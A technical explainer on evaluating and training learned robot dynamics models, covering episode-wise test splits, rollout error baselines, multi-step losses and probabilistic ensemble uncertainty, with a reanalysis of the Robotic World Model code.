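The test data should consist of whole episodes. Neighbouring time steps are nearly identical, so a random split puts almost the same data in the training and test sets. The published Robotic World Model code has this flaw because it cuts the recording into 40-step windows and assigns them to training or testing at random, although adjacent windows share 39 of their 40 steps. Singh instead trained five sets of models, each on eight episodes, and tested each set on the remaining two, so that every episode served as test data once.

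Splitting by episode requires knowing where episodes end. The published file joins all ten episodes without marking the boundaries, and 352 of its 9,961 windows run from the end of one episode into the start of the next. Singh found the boundaries by looking for rows where every joint velocity and action was zero. In a separate experiment, training on some of the physically impossible transitions across these boundaries did not make rollouts worse. But a window that crosses a boundary can carry test data into the training set.

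The next step is to start the model from many true states in the test episodes, replay the recorded actions, and compare each prediction with the recorded state. With $N$ starting points and $d$ numbers in the state, one suitable measure of error at horizon $h$ is

$$E(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{Nd} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left( \frac{\hat s^{(n)}_{h,j} - s^{(n)}_{h,j}}{c_j} \right)^2}$$

Here $c_j$ is the standard deviation of state dimension $j$ in the training data. Dividing by it puts angles, speeds and positions on a common scale. A dimension that hardly varied in training has a tiny $c_j$, so its error can dominate the total, and it helps to look at each dimension separately as well. To avoid this problem, Singh pooled the squared errors of all dimensions and then divided by their average scale.

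Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, use a related score, $R^2(h)$. For each dimension, they divide the mean squared error at horizon $h$ by the variance of the true states and subtract the result from 1, then average over dimensions. A perfect forecast scores 1, one that is only as accurate as always predicting the average state scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

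Plotting the error against $h$ shows where the forecast stops being useful. The plot should make clear whether each point is the error at step $h$ or the average over all steps up to $h$. Singh reports the average. If the error is 0.1 for the first ninety steps and 1.0 for the last ten, the average at step 100 is only 0.19.

The curve also needs baselines that use no learned dynamics. Always predicting the training mean gives an $E(h)$ of about 1 at every horizon. Repeating the last observed state gives an error near zero at first, because the state changes little in one step. The error rises to about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ once the state is independent of its starting point, since the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one. For repetitive motion such as walking, a third baseline repeats the most recent cycle. A model that does worse than these baselines at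 some horizon is not useful for forecasting at that horizon, however low its training loss.

The number of independent tests is much smaller than the number of starting points. A 1,000-step episode contains 601 400-step windows, but only two that don't overlap. Singh therefore counted the ten episodes as 20 independent trajectories, each with 32 steps of true history and 368 steps of forecast, and estimated uncertainty by resampling whole trajectories instead of single time steps. Training the same model from several random seeds doesn't add test data. When an earlier version of the analysis treated each combination of seed and trajectory as a separate case, 15 of 16 confidence intervals were too narrow.

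Comparing two models on only a few test trajectories gives weak evidence, even if every trajectory favours the same model. If the models are equally good, each trajectory is equally likely to favour either one, so all four out of four favour the same model with probability $2/2^4$, or one in eight. With ten trajectories, that probability falls to $2/2^{10}$, or about 0.002.

### What a single error figure hides

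The following figures come from one pair of held-out episodes. Each figure is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute true values, averaged over all steps up to the horizon. In teacher forcing, every training input was a true recorded state, while in rollout training, the model learned from predictions made from its own outputs. The third model is a recurrent state-space model, a common design for latent world models.

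| Forecast | 1 step | 8 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last state | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.756 | 0.993 |
| Robotic World Model, teacher forcing | 0.093 | 0.339 | 1.085 | 4.568 |
| Robotic World Model, rollout training | 0.123 | 0.329 | 0.480 | 0.586 |
| State-space model, teacher forcing | 0.076 | 0.369 | 2.213 | 6.372 |

The state-space model has the lowest one-step error of the four models but the largest error at 368 steps. The model with the worst one-step error is the best at both long horizons. The table covers only four trajectories, and Singh cautions that the state-space model's failure may come from how it was rebuilt. Still, the table shows that one-step error can be a poor guide to rollout error. One step is 20 milliseconds, so predicting that the state won't change is already within 8% of the truth, and the one-step score mostly measures small differences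 in a forecast that is easy to get roughly right. Every input is also a true state, so the score doesn't measure how the model behaves on its own predictions.

An average over trajectories can also mislead because a few runaway rollouts can dominate it. After longer training, the gap between teacher forcing and rollout training at 368 steps was 2.87 on one trajectory and between 0.66 and 0.89 on the other three. The average of 1.29 is well above those three gaps and less than half the largest. Showing every trajectory's curve, or at least the median and the worst case, avoids this problem.

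Replaying recorded actions also cannot test a model's predictions for action sequences that nobody tried, because the recording contains no outcomes for them. All the actions in Singh's data came from a single policy, whereas a planner compares many other sequences. To check that the models respond to actions, Singh gave them the actions from a different trajectory, which greatly increased the error. This shows that the actions influence the forecast, but not that the model would correctly predict the effects of unfamiliar actions.

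### An action one step late

The test also depends on pairing each state with the right action. In the Robotic World Model data, each row holds a state and the action that produced it. Singh worked this out from the rows where an episode restarts, in which all twelve action values are exactly zero. A policy network would not normally output exact zeros, but the simulation software Isaac Lab writes them at a reset. The training code uses the correct pairing, but the evaluation code takes the action from the previous row, so the model has to predict each state from an action that is one step out of date.

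The mistake is easy to miss because consecutive actions are similar and the forecasts still look reasonable. The wrong actions raised the published trained model's error by 55% at one step and by 37% over 32 steps. Over 100 steps, the estimated increase was 8%, with an interval from a 10% decrease to a 25% increase. By then, errors from the rollout itself may have hidden the effect of the wrong actions.

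But the effect does not always fade. For Singh's rollout-trained models, tested on the episodes they had trained on, the late action raised the error by 125% at one step and 209% over 100 steps. This is partly because these models were already more accurate on those episodes. At eight steps, the late action changed both models' forecasts by about the same amount, but that amount was a larger share of the smaller error. No fixed factor can therefore correct the results of a test with misaligned actions.

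Misaligned actions can also change which model appears better. Over eight steps, Singh's rollout-trained models outperformed the teacher-forced ones on all ten episodes with the correct actions, but on only four with the late actions. Over 368 steps, they did better on all ten with either set of actions. Eight of the ten episodes were training data.

A simple check is to score the model with the actions shifted by one row in each direction. The correct pairing should usually give the lowest error at short horizons, but a small test set may not show which pairing is correct. On the two held-out episodes, the late action did not measurably change the one-step error of Singh's rollout-trained models.

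### Training on true states

Teacher forcing minimises the one-step error at recorded states:

$$\sum_t \| f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \|^2$$

Training a dynamics model on one-step predictions takes the least compute. Each transition is a separate example, so training can process them in any order and in parallel. The gradient passes through the model only once, which keeps optimisation simple.

The loss does not measure how the model behaves at a slightly wrong state, so two networks with the same training loss can respond very differently to their own errors.

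One improvement that takes little extra compute is to keep the training loss unchanged and choose among the trained models by their rollout error. Benechehab and colleagues point out that Nagabandi and colleagues used a multi-step loss only for validation. This can reject a model that diverges, but it doesn't improve any of the candidates.

### Adding predicted states to the training data

Another approach trains the model on inputs like those it receives during a rollout. The model predicts $\hat s_1$ from a true state $s_0$. A new training example then uses $\hat s_1$ and the recorded action $a_1$ as input and the true state $s_2$ as the target. Repeating this along the recording gives examples for later steps. Venkatraman and colleagues (2015) and Talvitie (2014 and 2017) developed versions of this method, which Asadi and colleagues describe as preparing the model for the "fake" inputs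 it generates.

The new examples teach the model to correct its errors. Suppose a pole leans at 8° but the model predicts 9°. The target for the next step is the angle the pole reaches from 8°, so training pulls the rollout back toward the true trajectory. In the error recursion, this can lower the rate at which existing errors grow.

But the target differs from what the real system would do at the predicted state. A pole that truly leaned at 9° would fall faster than one at 8°. If the training data also include real transitions from 9°, the model receives two conflicting targets for nearly the same input, and fitting one increases the error on the other. The method is safest when the real system never visits the predicted states, because then the data contain no real transitions that conflict with the targets.

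The extra examples also go out of date because the model's predictions change as its weights change, so the training program has to generate new ones. Each update still treats a predicted state as fixed data, so training doesn't use the loss at step two to improve the prediction at step one.

### Scoring several steps at once

A multi-step loss removes that last limitation by passing the gradient back through the whole rollout. Benechehab and colleagues define it as a weighted sum:

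$$\sum_{j=1}^{h} \alpha_j \, \| \hat s_{t+j} - s_{t+j} \|^2, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{h} \alpha_j = 1$$

The rollout starts at the true state $s_t$ and uses the recorded actions. Setting $h = 1$ gives ordinary teacher forcing. (Some papers, including this one, use the name "teacher forcing" for the method of adding predicted states, so it is worth checking what an author means by it.)

The one-parameter model $f(s) = \theta s$ shows the effect of passing the gradient through both prediction steps. Its two-step prediction from $s_0$ is $\theta^2 s_0$. If training treats the first prediction, $\hat s_1 = \theta s_0$, as fixed data, the derivative of the second prediction with respect to $\theta$ is $\theta s_0$. The derivative is $2\theta s_0$ if the gradient passes through both steps, because $\theta$ also affects $\hat s_1$. Training can then reduce the second-step error by improving the first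 prediction as well as by correcting for its error in the second step.

Measurement noise is another reason to fit a model over more than one step. Suppose the true system is $s_{t+1} = \rho s_t$ with $\rho$ positive, and each later observation $o$ includes random noise of variance $v$. The one-step estimate of $\rho$ is $o_{t+1}/s_t$, with variance $v/s_t^2$. The two-step estimate is $\sqrt{o_{t+2}/s_t}$, with variance of about $v/(4\rho^2 s_t^2)$ when the noise is small. The two-step variance is lower whenever $\rho$ exceeds one half, because a small error in $\rho$ then changes the two-step prediction more than the one-step prediction, while the noise variance is the same. The square root introduces some bias, but in simulations, giving the two steps equal weight reduced the variance and added no significant bias.

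Benechehab and colleagues then trained neural networks on eight datasets from three simulated tasks: cart-pole swing-up, swimmer and half-cheetah. They added noise of up to 5% of each state's range and measured the average $R^2$ over the first 50 steps. On most of the datasets, the multi-step loss clearly helped when there was noise, often more so as the noise grew. Results were less consistent on one half-cheetah dataset, possibly because of optimisation problems.

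They set the weights in proportion to $\beta^j$ and searched for the best $\beta$. Equal weights would let later steps dominate the loss, because errors at those steps tend to be larger. For a ten-step loss, the best $\beta$ averaged about 0.5, which puts about 88% of the weight on the first three steps, so in practice the loss was much closer to a three-step loss.

Training on longer rollouts takes more time and memory, because the computer has to run the steps in order and keep intermediate results for the gradient. The gradient contains a product of Jacobians, so it can become very large or very small as the rollout gets longer. Even the one-parameter example has extra points where the derivative of the loss is zero, and training can stop at the wrong one.

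### The Robotic World Model result

Robotic World Model uses rollout training with eight predicted steps and claims that this gives better long forecasts than teacher forcing. Singh tested the claim by training one version with each method for 2,500 iterations, using three random seeds for each of the five splits.

The average error over the 368 forecast steps of the 20 held-out trajectories was 5.9 times as high with teacher forcing as with rollout training. Rollout training had the lower error in all ten episodes. These ten results are not fully independent, because models from different splits shared most of their training episodes. They also all come from one robot with one gait.

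The factor of 5.9 also makes sense only alongside the baselines. On one held-out pair, Singh's normalised error was 0.54 for rollout training, 0.94 for predicting the training mean and 3.8 for teacher forcing. So the factor compares a model that still gave some useful information after seven seconds with one that had become worse than predicting the training mean. The ratio would probably have been smaller if both models had worked.

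At one step, the order reversed. Across Singh's 300 non-overlapping short windows, teacher forcing had the lower relative error by 0.009, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.013. This makes sense because teacher forcing trains on one-step prediction. The difference was less consistent across episodes, with only six of the ten showing it in the same direction.

After 10,000 training iterations, the advantage of rollout training rose steadily with the horizon on the one pair of episodes that Singh tested. Teacher forcing had 1.16 times the error of rollout training over eight steps, 2.6 times over 100 and 4.6 times over 368. Training on eight-step rollouts therefore helped most at horizons far beyond eight steps, probably because even a short rollout exposes the model to its own small errors, and learning to keep them from growing helps at every later step.

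Longer training rollouts weren't clearly better for about the same amount of computing. At 2,500 iterations, training on 32-step rollouts gave lower error than training on 8-step ones, but each iteration took 1.81 times as much computing. When the 8-step version trained for twice as many iterations, using slightly more total computing than the 32-step version, the 32-step version had lower error in one of four comparisons and higher error in another, with no clear difference in the other two.

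Rollout training also did not produce useful forecasts with every type of network. At 368 steps, it cut the normalised error of a plain feedforward network from 110 under teacher forcing to 1.4, and that of a transformer from 13 to 2.0. Both were still worse than predicting the training mean, so a large improvement over teacher forcing can still leave a forecast useless. The state-space model's error rose from 5.4 to 9.3. Singh had not tuned these alternatives, so the results are weak evidence of which architecture is best.

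All the models used about 0.13% as many transitions as the original work. More data would better cover the states that a rollout visits, and could widen or narrow the gap.

### Predicting several steps directly

The methods so far all feed predictions back into the model. A direct multi-step model avoids this by taking the true starting state and a whole sequence of actions:

$$\hat s_{t+h} = f_h(s_t, a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+h-1})$$

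Asadi and colleagues train a separate function $f_h$ for each horizon $h$ from 1 to $H$, and every prediction starts from the same true state. When a policy chooses the actions, it uses the intermediate predictions to select the next action, but those predictions never become inputs to the dynamics model. A bad prediction at step three can therefore affect the state predicted at step four only by changing the policy's action.

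The paper also compares bounds on the error in predicted total reward. A one-step model's error at step $h$ affects the remaining $H - h$ steps, so it counts $H - h$ times, whereas with direct prediction each horizon's error counts once. For $H = 8$, this reduces one part of the bound from 28 times a constant to 7 times the same constant. The other part, which comes from having to learn about longer action sequences, stays the same. The comparison assumes that the error of the direct functions grows slowly with the horizon, which the paper shows for a particular class of networks.

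Direct prediction requires training $H$ functions instead of one, although a rollout takes the same amount of computation. In tests with horizons of up to eight steps on a cart and pole, a two-link swinging arm and a simulated lunar lander, total running time was less than double that of a one-step model. Policies trained with the direct model did as well as or better than those trained with the one-step model.

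Learning each horizon separately also ignores the fact that the same dynamics apply at every step. The predictions for steps four and five can be inconsistent, and each function has to learn from scratch what a one-step model learns once. Predicting beyond $H$ steps still requires feeding predictions back in as inputs.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Any-step Dynamics Model Improves Future Predictions for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use only one function, a recurrent network that takes a state and any number of actions from 1 to a maximum $m$ and predicts the state that follows the last action. Training gives equal weight to each number of actions. At each step of a rollout, the program picks a random number $k$ and predicts the next state from the state $k$ steps before it and the $k$ actions in between.

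For the first few steps, the chosen state is often a real observation. After $m$ steps, every available state is a prediction, so errors can still compound, but over fewer predictions. Each prediction spans $(m+1)/2$ steps on average, so a forecast of $H$ steps passes through roughly $2H/(m+1)$ predictions instead of $H$. With $m = 5$, a 100-step forecast passes through about 33. However, each rollout needs several recorded steps to start from, and the network has to handle many more combinations of inputs.

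### When one-step training is enough

Multi-step methods are not always better. In *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, which extends their 2025 paper *Learning with Imperfect Models*, Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare three models: a one-step model trained in the ordinary way, a one-step model trained with a multi-step loss, and a direct multi-step model. They study stable linear systems, where they can calculate exactly how the errors behave as the amount of data grows.

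If the model observes the full state and can represent the true dynamics, ordinary one-step training has the lowest error at both short and long horizons, followed by the multi-step loss and then direct prediction. The system $s_{t+1} = \rho s_t + \text{noise}$, whose state is a single number and which has no actions, shows why. A one-step model estimates $\rho$ from $N$ transitions and squares the estimate to predict two steps ahead. Its extra squared error due to limited data is about $4\rho^2/N$ times the noise variance. A direct model estimates $\rho^2$ from targets that contain two steps of noise, and its extra error is about $(1 + 3\rho^2)/N$ times the noise variance.

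At $\rho = 0.5$, the two figures are $1.00/N$ and $1.75/N$, a clear advantage for the one-step model. At $\rho = 0.95$, they are $3.61/N$ and $3.71/N$, almost a tie. In systems with several state variables, the advantage can remain even when one of them is close to instability.

The order of the three methods reverses when observations contain only part of the state, or include measurement noise, but the model is fitted as if each one were the complete state. More data can't remove the resulting error. The direct model has the lowest error because it is fitted separately for each horizon. A one-step model trained with a multi-step loss has to predict with powers of a single matrix, but training selects the matrix that works best over the whole horizon. Ordinary one-step training selects the matrix that is best for the first step, regardless of the error at later steps.

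In one example, the true system's largest eigenvalue was 0.9, but the model was fit to noisy observations of only one of the two state variables. The factor that best predicted the next observation was 0.99, so over many steps the rollout decayed far more slowly than the real system.

This agrees with the results of Benechehab and colleagues, who found that multi-step losses helped most with noisy observations. Singh's result for the walking robot seems harder to reconcile with the theory if the 45 recorded numbers describe the state well. But the theory covers linear models, which are accurate everywhere if they are accurate in one region, so it doesn't account for the rise in error when a rollout moves outside the training data. Neural networks have that problem even when they observe the full state, and rollout training can reduce it. Somalwar and colleagues also tested a small nonlinear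 system and found the same ordering as in the linear theory, but their models used quantities that made the dynamics nearly linear.

### Better forecasts and better control

A model that predicts better doesn't necessarily control better. Somalwar and colleagues used their three types of model to plan 20 steps ahead in a fully observed linear system. Ordinary one-step training gave both the best predictions and the best control. But the direct multi-step model controlled the system better than the one-step model trained with a multi-step loss, even though in theory the direct model's predictions are less accurate.

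In a partially observed system, the choice of model mattered more. In one case, only the controller based on direct predictions kept the system stable. The paper suggests that long-horizon errors come mainly from the parts of the motion that fade most slowly, which are also the parts a controller most needs to get right.

Better forecasts also don't always improve control. In *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error* (2024), the conference version of their work, Benechehab and colleagues used a fixed dataset to train policies to swing up a pole. Without noise, two-step and four-step losses gave slightly higher total reward than a one-step loss. A ten-step loss did not, although its $R^2$ was better. With 1% noise, every policy did much worse, and the models with the best $R^2$ brought no improvement.

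Choosing the weights to maximise reward instead of $R^2$ helped only marginally in the noisy case. The paper suggests several possible causes, including the difficulty of optimising through a long rollout and the mismatch between prediction error and reward. A squared-error loss penalises every error in the predicted state, but planning depends on accuracy mainly where an error would change the chosen action.

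## Building a probabilistic ensemble and reading its variance

The models so far predict a single next state, with no estimate of uncertainty. The usual way to add one is a probabilistic ensemble, a group of networks that each predict a mean and a variance. The average of the predicted variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between the predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

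### A network that outputs a mean and a variance

For each number in the state, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. A raw network output can be negative, so the code passes the variance output through a function that is always positive, such as the exponential or the softplus, $\ln(1 + e^x)$. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) uses the softplus and adds a minimum variance of about one millionth for numerical stability.

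A recording contains next states but no variances, so $\sigma^2$ has no target of its own. Training instead treats the recorded value $y$ as a draw from a Gaussian with the predicted mean and variance, and makes that draw as probable as possible. The loss is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2 + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The fraction is the squared error divided by the variance, so for a given error it shrinks as $\sigma^2$ grows, while the logarithm increases. Their sum is smallest when $\sigma$ equals the size of the error. If the prediction is off by 0.1, the loss without its constant is −1.80 at $\sigma = 0.1$, −1.48 at $\sigma = 0.2$ and −1.00 at $\sigma = 0.05$. Understating the error by a factor of two therefore raises the loss more than overstating it by a factor of two.

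Suppose the data contain many transitions from nearly the same state, with noise of variance $v$, and the predicted mean is off by $b$. The average loss is smallest at $\sigma^2 = v + b^2$. The variance output includes the network's own error as well as the noise, so it estimates aleatoric uncertainty only where the mean is accurate. The variance can also become too small when a flexible network fits a training point exactly. The squared-error fraction in the loss is then zero, and the loss falls without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

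When the state has several dimensions, Chua and colleagues sum the loss over them, which treats the randomness in each dimension as independent. They consider the Gaussian reasonable if the distribution of outcomes has a single peak. It would poorly fit the motion of a pole balanced so finely that it might fall either way.

### Hard transitions that the network treats as noise

The likelihood can also stop a network from learning difficult parts of the dynamics. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\mu$ is $(\mu - y)/\sigma^2$, which is about $1/(\mu - y)$ once $\sigma$ matches the typical error. A point with an error of 0.01 then contributes a gradient of about 100, and one with an error of 0.5 contributes about 2. Training therefore keeps refining the easy points at the expense of the hard ones, which would dominate the gradient under a squared-error loss.

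Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained networks on a sine curve with very little noise. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates. A network trained on the likelihood still fit part of the curve badly after ten million updates, and it predicted a wide variance there. On a dataset of object motion, the likelihood-trained network gave high variance to a fraction of the transitions and mostly ignored them. These were the most important transitions, in which objects interacted physically. A user who read that variance as randomness in the system would conclude that nothing could improve the forecast there.

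Their remedy multiplies each point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary likelihood, and $\beta = 1$ gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. They found that $\beta = 0.5$ generally gave the best balance between accuracy and likelihood.

Another option is the continuous ranked probability score, which *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) uses to train dynamics models. With $z = (y - \mu)/\sigma$, and with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the standard normal density and cumulative distribution, the score is

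$$\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z) - 1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right]$$

If $\sigma$ shrinks to zero while the prediction error stays fixed, this score approaches the absolute error, whereas the likelihood loss grows without limit. For large errors, the score grows roughly in proportion to the error, and its gradients with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stay bounded. In the paper's experiments, rollout training with this score stayed finite on every system and horizon, while the likelihood loss sometimes produced gradients orders of magnitude larger.

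### Several members

A single network's variance output mainly reflects the errors it made on its training data. To estimate the uncertainty due to limited data, practitioners train several networks of the same design. Chua et al. and Lakshminarayanan et al. both use five.

The members differ because each starts from different random weights and trains on the examples in a different order. Chua and colleagues also give each member its own bootstrap sample, drawing $N$ transitions with replacement from the $N$ recorded ones. The chance that a given transition is left out is $(1 - 1/N)^N$, or about 37%, so each member trains on about 63% of the distinct transitions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their results worse, and that random weights and shuffling provided enough variety. For recordings at fifty steps a second, resampling single transitions probably adds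 little variety, because a missing transition usually has near-identical neighbours still in the sample.

*Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that training runs from different random starting weights ended in quite different functions, while networks taken from different points in a single run made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart. Five checkpoints saved during one run are therefore a poor substitute for five separately trained members.

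Practice has changed little since. At each training step, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picks a random ensemble member and a random batch of transitions, then updates that member to lower its negative log-likelihood on the batch.

### Splitting the total variance

To combine the members, imagine choosing one of the $M$ members at random and drawing the next state from its Gaussian. The mean of this procedure is $\bar\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \mu_i$. A draw from member $i$ has an average square of $\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2$. Averaging over the members and subtracting the squared overall mean gives the total variance:

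$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \left(\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2\right) - \bar\mu^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

This is the law of total variance, and surveys such as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) give the two terms these labels. The equation is exact, but the labels are only as accurate as the networks' outputs. For example, if a member fits a hard transition poorly and predicts a larger variance there as a result, its misfit appears in the aleatoric term.

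In this example, five members predict one component of the next state, each with $\sigma_i = 0.05$. The table compares an input inside the training data with one outside it.

| | Inside the data | Outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| Members' means | 1.00, 1.02, 0.98, 1.01, 0.99 | 0.4, 1.9, 1.2, −0.3, 0.8 |
| Overall mean | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Average of the variances | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Variance of the means | 0.0002 | 0.548 |
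| Disagreement (its square root) | 0.014 | 0.74 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.052 | 0.742 |

Disagreement between ensemble members contributes about 7% of the total variance inside the region covered by the training data and more than 99% outside it. Inside that region, nearly all of the forecast's uncertainty comes from noise. Any single member would have predicted a standard deviation of 0.05 in both regions.

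Lakshminarayanan and colleagues summarise the members by one Gaussian with the overall mean and total variance, which makes intervals easy to compute. This summary is crude outside the training data. The five members together put about 1% of the probability between 0.5 and 0.7, a gap between their narrow peaks, while the single Gaussian puts about 10% there. The gap means little, though, because five members trained from other starting weights would leave gaps elsewhere.

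Five members also give only a rough estimate of the disagreement. If their means were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard deviation computed from five of them (dividing by $M - 1$, not $M$) would be between about 0.4 and 1.5 times the true value 90% of the time. Chance could easily explain a difference between 0.014 and 0.02, but the difference between 0.014 and 0.74 is far too large for that.

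The variance of the means also misses disagreement about anything other than the mean. If two members both predict a mean of 1.00, but one gives a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other 0.5, the epistemic term is zero even though their forecasts are very different. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) therefore supplements the variance split with the entropy split, whose mutual-information term is positive whenever the members' distributions differ.

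### Agreement on the data and freedom elsewhere

The training loss measures prediction error only on recorded states and actions, so training moves all members toward similar predictions there, whatever their starting weights. The loss does not depend on their predictions elsewhere, such as at the 20° pole angle in the earlier example.

Chua and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve. The points cover two stretches of the input with a wide gap between them. The members of their ensemble make similar predictions near the points and tend to make different ones away from them.

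Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use a formula that shows where the disagreement comes from. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the trained function is approximately

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + Q(x)\,\big(Y - f_0(X)\big)$$

Here $f_0$ is the network's random function before training, $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and targets, and $Q(x)$ determines how much of the correction at each training input carries over to $x$. At a training input, the correction carries over completely, which cancels $f_0$ and leaves the target. Elsewhere, some of $f_0$ remains, and it differs between ensemble members.

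For example, suppose there is a single training point. The members' starting functions have variance $v$ at every input, and their values at $x$ and at the training point have correlation $c$. If a fraction $c$ of the correction at the training point carries over to $x$, the trained predictions at $x$ have variance $v(1 - c^2)$. This variance is zero at the training point, $0.75v$ where the correlation has dropped to one half, and $v$ where the training point has no influence.

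The targets do not appear in that expression, so in this approximation disagreement depends on where the data lie and how the networks were initialized, but not on how the system behaves. Smooth and abrupt dynamics would produce the same disagreement at the same distance from the data. Networks of finite width also differ in how corrections at the training points carry over to other inputs, and this part of the disagreement does depend on the targets. In a small regression example, Kobayashi and colleagues found that this part varied with an input's direction relative to the data, while the part due to initialization varied with distance.

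Young derives the variance of the predictions for an ensemble that fits its data exactly. The variance is $\alpha^2 \lVert x_\perp \rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the initial weights and $x_\perp$ is the part of the input that lies in directions the data do not cover. Doubling $\alpha$ therefore doubles the standard deviation of the predictions, even if the data and the system stay the same. In experiments, the formula matched the measured variance with a median relative error of 1.9%.

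Ensemble members are not guaranteed to differ outside the training data. Young also proves that disagreement can shrink to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays constant, if the training procedure leads every member to the same function. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) found that disagreement between image classifiers shrank as the networks became wider. High disagreement shows that the data and training together did not determine the prediction, but members can also agree on a wrong prediction.

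### The variance output away from the data

Chua and colleagues found that the variance output occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded toward infinity outside the training data, where it is as unconstrained as the mean. The variance of a Gaussian process, an older kind of model they use for comparison, stays bounded and changes smoothly.

Their remedy limits the logarithm of the variance, $\ell = \ln \sigma^2$, in two steps:

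$$\ell \leftarrow \ell_{\max} - \mathrm{softplus}(\ell_{\max} - \ell), \qquad \ell \leftarrow \ell_{\min} + \mathrm{softplus}(\ell - \ell_{\min})$$

Softplus returns almost its input when the input is large and positive, and almost zero when it is large and negative. A value well between the bounds therefore passes through nearly unchanged, while an extreme one ends up close to a bound. With $\ell_{\min} = -10$ and $\ell_{\max} = -2$, a raw value of −6 stays at about −6, which is a standard deviation of 0.05. A raw value of 5 would be a standard deviation of 12, but it becomes about −2, which is a standard deviation of 0.37. A raw value of −20 becomes about −10, a standard deviation of 0.007. The bounds are trainable, and a small penalty keeps the upper one from rising and the lower one from falling beyond the range found on the training data.

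Bounding the predicted variance prevents absurd values, but outside the training data the output is still arbitrary within the bounds. The standard deviation of 0.05 in the second worked case would pass through unchanged, even though the members' means there span more than two units. The output can also sit at the lower bound, which makes a member's forecast most confident at a state absent from its training data. The upper bound prevents the variance from reflecting noise greater than any in the training data.

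### A loss that drives the variance to zero

A variance output can also collapse on the training data themselves if the loss is wrong. Some code draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalises its squared error. Write the sample as $\mu + \sigma z$, where $z$ is a standard normal random number. Its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(\mu + \sigma z - y)^2 = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

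because $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so the cross term vanishes. Whatever the mean and however noisy the data, this is smallest at $\sigma = 0$. The loss has no counterpart to the division by $\sigma^2$ that makes a small variance expensive in the likelihood.

Singh found this loss in the code for the uncertainty-aware follow-up to the Robotic World Model. The follow-up's paper had interpreted the low predicted variance as a sign that the robot's environment was nearly free of randomness. Because the robot data might really contain little noise, Singh generated 4,000 points whose known noise varied by a factor of 25 across the inputs, and trained the same variance output on them under each loss, with three random seeds.

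When trained with the sampled squared error, the model predicted a standard deviation that was typically 22 times too small and almost identical at every input. When trained with the likelihood, it got the overall level right, with a median ratio of predicted to true noise of 0.98, but captured little of how the noise varied across inputs. Its predictions varied by a factor of between 1.02 and 3.67, depending on the seed, while the true noise varied by a factor of 25. In a later check, only 11 of 20 seeds produced predictions that tracked the noise clearly enough to meet the threshold Singh had set in advance. The test used a single output with no recurrent network before it, so it isolates the effect of the loss but doesn't reproduce the full model.

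On the robot data, the released model's ensemble members predicted a standard deviation about 1,800 times smaller than the actual one-step error. Across 28 of Singh's own training runs, the allowed range for the variance output narrowed at a nearly constant rate per iteration under the sampled squared error and widened under the likelihood. The size of $\sigma$ under the faulty sampled squared error therefore depends on how long training runs and doesn't reflect how noisy the robot's motion is.

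The bounds did not prevent this because the follow-up's code defines the upper bound as the lower bound plus a trainable gap. The penalty narrows the gap but does not stop the lower bound from falling along with $\sigma$. Chua and colleagues' version penalises a falling lower bound directly, but Singh did not test whether that would prevent the collapse.

The mistake seems to be rare. Singh examined ten public codebases that use this kind of bounded output. Nine train it with the likelihood, and one offers the sampled squared error as an option. The follow-up's own policies also never used the collapsed variance, because the code passes them only the disagreement. In the worked cases above, a collapse that brought every $\sigma_i$ near zero would reduce the total standard deviation from 0.052 to 0.014 inside the data and leave it at 0.74 outside.

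### Turning the outputs into one score

A planner or a stopping rule usually needs a single uncertainty score for each prediction. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) collects the scores that different methods use. The table below gives one-dimensional versions of the main ones, with their values in the two worked cases, and adds a divergence score from a later paper.

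| Score | Definition | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member variance | $\max_i \sigma_i^2$ | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Disagreement | standard deviation of the $\mu_i$ | 0.014 | 0.74 |
| Largest pairwise difference | $\max_{i,j} \lvert \mu_i - \mu_j \rvert$ | 0.04 | 2.2 |
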